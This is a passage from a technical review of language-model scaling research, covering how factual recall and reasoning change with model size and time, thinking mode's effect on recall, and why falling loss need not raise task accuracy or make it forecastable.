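In scores published by developers, accuracy at a fixed model size rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It rose by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.6 on MMLU itself. On SimpleQA it rose by only 0.03, although just ten of the models had published scores for that test. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the rise on GPQA Diamond can't all come from better use of each parameter.

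Li explains the contrast using the counting argument for unrelated facts, which implies that better training can fit a procedure into fewer parameters, but not a fact that can't be worked out. Real models may be well below the storage limit, though. If so, training on more repetitions of each fact could raise recall at a fixed size, so the flat trend describes how developers have trained models so far.

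### A replication and a revision

The first version of the study drew attention mainly for estimating the sizes of closed models, which developers keep secret. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the code and found two serious problems.

One was a hidden floor on the scores. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a tier. The paper said negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly on many hard questions, and it made the line relating accuracy to size too shallow. Removing the floor and the flawed questions raised the gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in size from about 15 points to 28. A 30-point lead then implied a model 12 times as large, instead of 110 times.

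The other problem was faulty questions. The two researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400, or about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about scientists who share a name with another researcher. Others didn't make clear which place or institution they were about.

With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from about 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. The two researchers did not consider this estimate reliable either. They took the size of the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices.

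The finding about time held up because the monthly gain stayed within 0.4 points of zero when the analysis adjusted for differences between developers, excluded thinking models, excluded the open models that define the tiers, or used a different floor.

The study's author accepted the criticism and explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review before publication. The estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the combination of scoring rules and calibration models. The author conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

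The revised version, whose results appear above, scores wrong answers as zero instead of penalizing them, which also makes the floor irrelevant. The results exclude 89 questions that Li's own check flagged, leaving 1,311. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. On the revised fitted line, a five-point increase in accuracy doubles the estimated size, and very few of the open models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more. The probes are therefore much better evidence about how recall varies with size and time than about the size of any closed model.

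### A 3-billion-parameter model trained to reason

The most striking result for a small model comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*. They worked at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo and started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an existing base model. All their own work went into further training:

1. They trained the model on worked solutions from stronger models, covering mathematics, programming, science and general instructions. They kept several different solutions to the same problem and removed those that failed automatic checks.
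2. They continued with only the hard cases. Each solution had to be at least 5,000 tokens long, and their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model had to have failed the problem in at least six of eight attempts.
3. They used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, first in mathematics, then in programming and science. The training gave most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time. A later stage in mathematics rewarded shorter correct solutions.
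4. They collected correct solutions from the models produced along the way and trained a single model on them. A last round of reinforcement learning improved how well it followed instructions.

The table compares the result with those of larger models, using scores that Xu and colleagues collected. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
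|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 89.3% | 80.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 73.8% | 62.0% | 76.2% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 14 billion | 73.6% | 50.3% | 56.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 90.2% | 76.7% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 93.2% | 90.0% | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 90.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
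| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3% | 95.4% | 85.0% | 87.6% |

VibeThinker-3B roughly matches DeepSeek V3.2 on the first three tests but trails it by 12 points on GPQA Diamond. Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the results, because the researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the tests. The model also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at programming contest problems from April and May 2026, shortly before its release in June.

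Extra computation at test time raised scores more in mathematics than in science. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, checked five key claims in each solution and chose the answer with the best-supported solutions. This raised its score from 89.3% to 95.4% on HMMT (mathematics) and from 70.2% to 72.9% on GPQA Diamond (science).

Xu and colleagues propose that checkable reasoning can be compressed into a small model, while broad knowledge needs many parameters to cover the facts. Their scores support the claim about reasoning much better than the claim about knowledge. GPQA Diamond is their only knowledge test, and Qwen3.5-4B, which is almost as small as VibeThinker-3B, beats it by six points. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scores within a point of DeepSeek V3.2, which is 48 times larger. If the test mainly measured stored facts, that difference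 in size should produce a larger gap in scores.

Li uses GPQA Diamond as an example of a reasoning-heavy test, whereas here it serves as a test of knowledge. Its questions need both specialist knowledge and several steps of working, so a low score could reflect a weakness in either. Running VibeThinker-3B on SimpleQA, or on Li's questions, would test the knowledge half of the hypothesis much more directly.

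### Larger siblings still reason better

VibeThinker-3B was trained very differently from the models it matched. Comparing models from the same family shows the effect of size more clearly. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) compared two such pairs, running each model ten times on tests of mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference (points) |
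|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 59.4% (8 billion) | 65.8% (32 billion) | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 59.5% (20 billion) | 66.9% (120 billion) | 7.4 |

Both differences are roughly 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters. On the simple arithmetic tasks that Srivastava and colleagues used, the same two Qwen3 models differed by only 2 points, so size seems to matter more on harder problems. Some of the science questions also need recall, which may account for part of the gap.

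The pure mathematics scores that Xu and colleagues list for GPT-OSS don't have this problem. The larger model led by 3 points on AIME, where both models scored near the maximum, and by 13 on HMMT. It led by 9 points on GPQA Diamond. Within this family, extra size helped more on at least one mathematics test than on the supposed test of knowledge.

Lin and Huang also had another language model compare the larger and smaller models' written reasoning on the questions that the larger model solved at least 60 percentage points more often (115 for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS). The larger models' most common advantage was in using a problem's constraints. They more often turned them into explicit conditions, ruled out impossible answers and checked intermediate steps, while the smaller models relied more on trial and error.

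This explanation is weaker evidence than the scores. The comparing model was told which model was right and asked why, so it would have named some advantage in every case. A fairer test would hide which answer was correct and include questions on which the smaller model did better.

These results suggest that better training can make up for a very large difference in size on a narrow set of procedural tasks. Size may still matter for those tasks. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters might do even better with exactly VibeThinker-3B's training, but nobody has tried this.

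### Does size help knowledge more than reasoning?

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on 24 benchmarks, divided into those that mostly need recall and those that mostly need reasoning. Within model families, the knowledge score rose with size more consistently than the reasoning score. For example, the largest Gemma 3 model scored substantially higher than the smallest on knowledge, but only modestly higher on reasoning.

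The consistency of the rise is better evidence than its size. Wang and colleagues rescaled the knowledge and reasoning scores separately, setting the worst result in each to 0 and the best to 1, so a gain of 0.2 in knowledge may not equal a gain of 0.2 in reasoning. They also caution that models of different sizes differ in training and design.

Their knowledge score depends partly on recognizing the correct answer among the options. In a separate experiment, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which became the right answer. Accuracy on SciQ, a science test from the knowledge group, dropped sharply in all six models. A model that could recall the answer unaided should have chosen "none of the above".

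Yang, Gao and Wu reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They had 15 models answer MMLU questions immediately, and then again after step-by-step reasoning. They treated immediate accuracy as a measure of knowledge and the change after reasoning as a measure of reasoning. Between the Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, immediate accuracy rose from 53.9% to 79.5%, while the change after reasoning rose only from −3.9 to +1.5 points.

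That comparison understates how much reasoning improved, because a model that starts with more right answers has fewer errors to correct. Yang and colleagues give the formula:

gain = correction rate × share wrong at first − spoiling rate × share right at first

Reasoning corrected 29.9% of the small model's wrong answers but made 32.8% of its right answers wrong, an effect known as overthinking. For the large model, the rates were 33.9% and 6.8%. If the large model had started with the small model's accuracy of 53.9% and kept its own rates, reasoning would have added 12 points instead of 1.5. Size therefore improved reasoning a good deal, mainly by making the model less likely to abandon a correct answer.

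Immediate accuracy isn't a pure measure of knowledge either, since a model can do some calculation without writing anything down.

The differences between subjects are more convincing. Averaged over the 15 models, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in politics. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they asked 16 models to reason step by step, reasoning scores rose in 14 of them, but knowledge scores rose in only 9, about as many as would be expected by chance.

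### What thinking mode does for recall

Thinking mode can help a model find a fact that its weights already hold. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this by switching thinking mode on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with web search disabled. Each model therefore had the same stored facts in both modes.

The questions came from SimpleQA Verified and from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only a single fact. Thinking mode helped on both sets, and the researchers found no sign that it helped more on questions that needed several steps, so better recall seems to explain most of the gain.

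They also measured how often at least one of up to 100 answers to a question was right. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking mode nearly doubled this share when the number of answers was large. This suggests the model had stored facts it almost never produced without thinking. But repeated attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly, especially when the answer is a year, so the gains with a single answer are easier to interpret.

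| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless text in place of the reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Thinking on | 27.9% | 56.9% |

For the middle row, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler produced more than three-quarters of the gain, apparently because the model used the computation on the extra tokens to retrieve the answer. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the effect wasn't only due to being in thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

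The content of the reasoning also mattered. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the earlier kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. To test whether such facts help, the researchers extracted them from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking off. The model did much better with these facts than with filler text of similar length.

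Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answer, but a smaller gap remained in comparisons between different attempts at the same question.

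Li found a smaller average benefit from thinking. In 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average and improved in 18 pairs. The gain was largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh, the most obscure, as we would expect if thinking retrieves stored facts and the models have stored very few from that tier. The average also includes very easy questions that most models answer anyway, which leaves less room for improvement than on SimpleQA Verified.

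A gain of 2.3 points corresponds to about 40% more parameters on Li's line, so thinking mode usually does little to close the gap between a small model and one ten times its size. The effect varied widely between models, from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the sixth tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4%, so thinking can sometimes help a model recall quite obscure facts.

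### When a model declines to answer

Some of the losses in thinking mode are probably due to caution, because several models declined more questions when they reasoned first. Li's scoring gives no credit for declining, even if the model has stored the answer.

This can make a newer model look much less knowledgeable than its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. On Li's line, a drop of 21.5 points would correspond to having less than a twentieth of the parameters. More plausibly, the newer model answers less readily, although Li points out that nobody has shown that Claude Sonnet 4 still holds the missing facts.

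Recall could also have improved over time without showing in the scores if models became more likely to decline questions. The first version of Li's study offers a partial check, because it penalized wrong answers, so a model that was likely to be wrong did better by declining. It found no gain over time either, with a fitted change of −0.1 points a month. If caution were hiding a large gain, we would expect the two scoring methods to disagree.

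Comparing a single small model with a single large one can still mislead, because models differ in how often they guess. On the three hardest tiers, when Google's smaller Gemma models didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time instead of declining. For Anthropic's Claude models, the average was 11%. Without a penalty for errors, the Gemma models gain points from lucky guesses, while the Claude models miss points on questions they declined but might have answered correctly. The scores therefore understate how many more facts the larger models have stored.

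## How can loss fall while accuracy on a task stays the same?

Loss on general text is an average over every token, and very few of those tokens relate to a given task. Loss on a test's right answers is more relevant, but it doesn't measure the probability of the wrong answers, and accuracy depends on which answer is most probable. In Marín's MMLU curve, for example, accuracy stays flat as loss falls. Among models trained on the same text, though, equal loss usually means roughly equal accuracy.

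### A rare skill barely moves the average

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a skill, such as writing the tens digit of a sum. If the loss on those tokens falls by one nat (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms), the probability of the right token is multiplied by about 2.7, for example from 0.10 to 0.27. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0001 nats, less than a hundredth of the drop expected from doubling Chinchilla's parameter count.

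Loss on individual tokens often changes very differently from the average loss. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues followed about 102,000 tokens of book text through the training of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Average loss fell gradually, but predictions of many tokens, mostly prepositions, punctuation and other tokens with little content, stopped improving early. Predictions of some other tokens got worse as the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained, while in larger models they got worse at first and then improved.

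Average loss could fall smoothly even if a model learns every skill in a sudden jump. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn separate skills one at a time, starting with those they use most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill is used with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + a), and learning any skill lowers the loss on the tokens that use it by the same amount. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove follows a smooth power law, roughly proportional to 1/n^a. With a = 1, learning the hundredth skill removes only about 1% of that remaining loss, even if accuracy on the skill goes from zero to perfect.

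Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence that skill frequencies in language models roughly follow such a law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss.

### The right answer can improve and still lose

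Measuring loss only on a test's correct answers avoids this averaging over unrelated text, but accuracy also depends on how the model ranks the options. The table shows three hypothetical models answering the same four-option question.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
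| Probability of each of the other two | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the right answer | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Right answer's share among the four options | 29% | 29% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model 2 gives the right answer twice the probability that Model 1 does, so its loss is 30% lower. But it also doubles the probability of each wrong answer, so the same wrong answer is still the most likely. If every question in a test were like this, accuracy would stay at zero. Model 3 has the same loss as Model 2 but gets the question right, because its most likely wrong answer has a lower probability than Model 2's.

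The same thing can happen without listed options if a model always writes its most probable answer. If the correct year or sum becomes more probable but is still only the second most probable answer, loss falls and accuracy stays the same. Exact-match scoring is a separate obstacle for long answers, because the whole answer has to match.

### From the answer's probability to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined how multiple-choice scoring weakens the link between compute and performance. The calculation for each question has four steps:

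1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which is minus the loss on that answer.
2. Convert it back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Score 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't.

The first two steps involve only the right answer, while the last two also depend on the wrong ones. With four options, the model always scores 1 if the right answer's share is above 50% and always scores 0 if it is below 25%. In between, the score depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong answers. A right answer with a 40% share scores 1 if the other three have 20% each, but scores 0 if one of them has 60%.

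Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect on five families of open models, using saved copies from different points in training for most of them.

| Family | Sizes used (parameters) |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111 million to 13 billion |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion |
| INCITE | 7 billion |
| LLM360 (Amber) | 7 billion |

They used 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. For every question, they calculated how strongly each kind of score correlated with training compute across the models in a family.

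On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting log-probability to probability did not change rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. The third step, which brings the wrong options into the calculation, reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to 40%. Accuracy had even lower correlations with compute. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern, and the full ordering of correlations from log-probability to accuracy held in 82% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the type of correlation.

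The last drop is partly due to how correlation works. If every model in a family gets a question right, accuracy on it has no correlation with compute, even though it is perfectly predictable. The drop from 90% to 40% is stronger evidence because both scores can vary continuously.

Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the link, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't solve this, because changes in the wrong options need not cancel out. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is likely enough to compete with the right answer. They do not establish how much a forecast would improve if it modelled every wrong option.

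They also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. In the question about the Earth's core, for example, a model that learns to expect the name of a substance will give all four options a higher probability. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones still varied by several orders of magnitude.

### When right and wrong options move apart

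Xia and colleagues had already found that larger OPT models assigned higher probability to both the right and the wrong options in multiple-choice tasks. They tested six model sizes throughout training on 74 tasks from BIG-bench, with two solved examples in each prompt, and took the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's answer. Larger models were better even at predicting strings of random tokens.

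Accuracy improved when the right options gained more probability than the wrong ones. On the six breakthrough tasks, the gap between right and wrong options began to widen in the 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter models just as accuracy began to rise sharply, when perplexity on general text was about 8. On the 12 linear tasks, accuracy rose throughout training, but the average perplexities of right and wrong options separated only near the end of training. The averages must miss some of the progress, because a small change can reverse the order of two options on one question and hardly move the average.

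Xia and colleagues plotted average accuracy on the 74 tasks against perplexity on general text and found that the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped, so models with equal perplexity had similar average accuracy whatever their size. Larger models did better than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens, but usually worse than smaller ones trained with the same compute. Scores on individual tasks fluctuated much more than the average. Every OPT model had also trained on the same text, and Xia and colleagues warned that the relationship between perplexity and accuracy might be less clear among models with different training text or designs.

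Accuracy can also stay flat because scores on different questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks, including one on arithmetic. They sorted the questions by difficulty and scored each by the right answer's share of the probability. As training compute grew, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, while scores on the hardest fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled at first. Overall performance began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions started rising again.

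One of the hardest MMLU questions is which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that small models overlook the negation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever".

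Their sorting method may exaggerate the contrast, because they judged difficulty by the scores of the same smaller models whose trends they plotted. Suppose those models were all biased toward the letter A, and the bias grew with size. Questions with A as the right answer would then look easy and show rising scores, while the others would look hard and show falling scores, without any change in knowledge. On the sample question from the easiest group, the average probabilities for A, B, C and D were 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, a pattern that a bias toward earlier letters could produce.

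### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that this depends mainly on whether the models trained on the same text. They compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models and fitted a curve linking loss on general text to loss on the right answers in a test:

L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on a given body of text can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, context length or the usual optimizer settings left it almost unchanged, and changing the tokenizer generally had a minor effect. Even replacing Llama's transformer design with Mamba, which doesn't use attention, made little difference.

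The next table shows four of their models, each after about 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a broader collection of web text. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The first loss column gives the average loss over five collections of general text, and the other loss columns give the loss on the right answers.

| Model and training text | General text | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
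|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417 million, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| Llama, 417 million, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| Mamba, 421 million, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| Mamba, 421 million, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text but very different losses on MMLU. Training on educational pages gave lower losses on the two exam-style tests and slightly higher losses on the two tests of common sense. On the educational pages within the general text, the first Llama model's loss was 2.90 and the second's was 3.29.

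As with Marín's results, the MMLU gap may have more to do with answer format than with knowledge. If the software scored letters, even a loss of 2.24 is worse than the 1.39 a model would get by giving each of the four letters equal probability. A slightly smaller Llama model trained on the same educational pages had an MMLU loss of 3.52, although its loss on general text was only 0.09 higher. A difference that large could easily come from learning to expect a letter, but not from learning a few more facts. The gap on ARC-Easy is smaller, but it is better evidence that the training text affects what a model knows, because ARC-Easy doesn't use letters.

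All these results concern loss, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues use as a substitute for accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a Mamba model's loss fell along the fitted curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance. So a curve can predict loss on the right answers well without predicting whether the model will answer more questions correctly.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the link between equal loss and equal ability the perplexity-capability correspondence. They compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep a model's internal values in a stable range. On ARC-Easy and a few other easy tests, accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both versions. The models had no more than 134 million parameters, so they could not have shown much about harder tasks. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers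 can use loss to compare model designs if the training text stays fixed, but that changing the text breaks the correspondence.

### Recall and arithmetic at the same loss

Du and colleagues provide the clearest direct comparison of recall and mathematics. They trained all their models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then plotted accuracy on each task against loss on the training text. On TriviaQA, models of different sizes fell on one nearly straight line, with a correlation of −0.994. On GSM8K's word problems, the models also shared a curve, but accuracy stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2, which weakened the correlation to −0.874.

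Ranking the models by loss put them in nearly the right order of accuracy on both tests, with a rank correlation of −0.975 for GSM8K and −0.996 for TriviaQA. But rank correlation measures only order, and the results at losses above 2.2 gave no sign that GSM8K accuracy would rise at lower losses. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. TriviaQA accuracy again depended on loss and hardly at all on size, while GSM8K accuracy stayed close to zero.

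Models trained on the same text to the same loss can still differ in reasoning ability. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues trained several model designs on 250 billion tokens from one dataset. Some models were looped, meaning they ran the same layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. Others had 24 separate layers, with a training penalty that pushed successive blocks of layers towards similar weights. The table shows average accuracy on four closed-book tests, including TriviaQA, and on six sets of mathematics word problems.

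| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.7% |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% |
| 24 layers, with the penalty | 7.38 | 12.5% | 36.4% |

The looped 12-layer model had a higher perplexity and recalled fewer facts than the ordinary 24-layer model, but it solved more word problems. The penalty left perplexity almost unchanged but raised accuracy on word problems by 7.1 points and recall by only 1.3. Those gains came from the best of five penalty settings, and the other four scored between 31.0% and 32.8% on word problems. Saunshi and colleagues also compared the models during training and found that, at equal loss, looped and ordinary models had about the same recall, but the looped models did better on word problems.

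However, recall didn't follow loss exactly. A model that looped only its middle layers had a perplexity of 7.81 but answered 11.0% of the closed-book questions, almost as many as the ordinary 24-layer model. The looped model scored slightly lower than the ordinary one on word problems, so looping doesn't always favour mathematics.

Loss may be a less reliable guide to arithmetic because accuracy depends on how many computation steps a model performs. Saunshi and colleagues also trained small models only to add lists of three-digit numbers. With 32 numbers to add, a single layer got almost every sum wrong. A single layer run 12 times was right 99.6% of the time, about as often as a model with 12 separate layers. Nakamura and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models fit this explanation, since those that used more experts per token did better on GSM8K at the same training loss.

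Further training can widen the differences between models with similar loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Some base models had similar losses but differed in accuracy on reasoning tasks after further training. In three of the five groups, a model with lower loss sometimes ended up less accurate than one with higher loss.

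None of these experiments measured how changing the training text affects closed-book recall or plain addition at equal loss. An effect on recall is a fairly safe inference, because models recall a fact much better when they have seen many documents about it, and two bodies of text can give the same average loss while covering different facts. The evidence for addition is less direct. Du and colleagues and Saunshi and colleagues tested their language models on word problems, which also require reading, and the models that added lists of numbers had no general text to predict.

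## How well has accuracy on single tasks been forecast?

Published forecasts that use smaller models to predict a larger model's accuracy on one task have typically missed by two to five percentage points. Conditions were favourable, because the larger model was trained on the same mix of text as the smaller ones, and the smaller ones already scored above chance. When the smaller models score at chance, the usual formulas have no trend to extend. Forecasts have missed by more on school word problems than on trivia, partly because scores on word problems vary more between models.

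### Loss first, then accuracy

Forecasters usually predict a model's loss on a task's right answers from its size and training data, then predict accuracy from that loss. Loss is easier to extend than accuracy because it starts to fall while accuracy is still at chance, although lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used these two formulas:

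task loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k × (task loss − L₀)))

The formula for loss has the same form as Chinchilla's, and the formula for accuracy is a sigmoid. Because k is negative, accuracy rises from b, which is usually near chance level, towards a + b as the loss falls. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b, where the curve is steepest. Each task needs its own constants.

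To fit the constants, Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They then forecast the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models. They scored the text of each answer because the ladder models are too small to answer multiple-choice questions by letter.

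The corrected Chinchilla constants can illustrate how such a forecast works. This example is not one of the team's own forecasts, because the constants describe general text instead of a single task. The sigmoid uses invented values for a four-option test: b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = −10 and L₀ = 2.1.

| | Largest ladder model | Smaller target model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.28 billion | 6.89 billion |
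| Training tokens | 256 billion | 3.95 trillion |
| Size term | 0.328 | 0.183 |
| Data term | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Predicted loss | 2.285 | 2.051 |
| Predicted accuracy | 35% | 71% |

Small errors in the predicted loss cause large errors in the predicted accuracy where the curve is steep. Overestimating the target's loss by 1% lowers the predicted accuracy from 71% to 68%, and a 3% overestimate lowers it to 60%.

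The next table shows the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of the true value, so a 10% error on a true accuracy of 70% is 7 percentage points. The middle column shows the sigmoid's error when it was given the model's true loss.

| Task | Error in loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in the full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
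| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

The two errors added up on ARC-Challenge but partly cancelled on Winogrande. When they cancel, the final error can be tolerable even if a curve is badly wrong. Bhagia and colleagues left Winogrande out of their main set of eight tasks because its scores were too noisy. The average error over those eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. Forecasts for MMLU, HellaSwag and two tests of common sense were within 2 points of the actual scores for both models.

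They also tried to predict which forecasts would fail. Tasks whose loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints of a ladder model tended to have larger errors in the accuracy step, with a correlation of 0.82 over ten tasks. But without Winogrande the correlation is only about 0.33, so fluctuation is a weak warning sign.

### The first published forecasts

Two developers had already published forecasts for their own flagship models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate. On some individual problems, larger models did worse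 even though the average improved steadily.

Meta used the two-step method to forecast Llama 3's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science test on which Bhagia and colleagues later found accuracy very hard to forecast. Each of these forecasts covered a single test that the developer had picked, so they provide little evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering 51 models from six families on 313 tasks. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of examples in the prompt. The network explained more than 95% of the variance in results held out at random.

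The tasks the network predicted best included a recall test, with questions drawn from the Wikidata database, and a set of sums on which accuracy jumps with model size. Because the missing results were chosen at random, the network's training data usually included the same model's accuracy on the same sums with a different number of examples, or a similar model's accuracy showing the same jump. The result is therefore little evidence that jumps can be predicted without such data.

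Predicting the scores of a model larger than any in the training data was much harder. When Ye and colleagues held out the largest GPT-3 model, the network explained 70% of the variance in its scores. For the largest PaLM model it explained only 15%, with a typical error of 27 points. Giving the network a tenth of that PaLM model's results raised the explained variance to 68%, so testing a new model on a few tasks predicts its scores far better than extrapolating from smaller models in the same family alone.

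### How often is the trend a straight line?

The most cited evidence against these forecasts comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had found that the average error over many tasks follows loss closely. For each task, they looked at whether accuracy stayed close to this formula:

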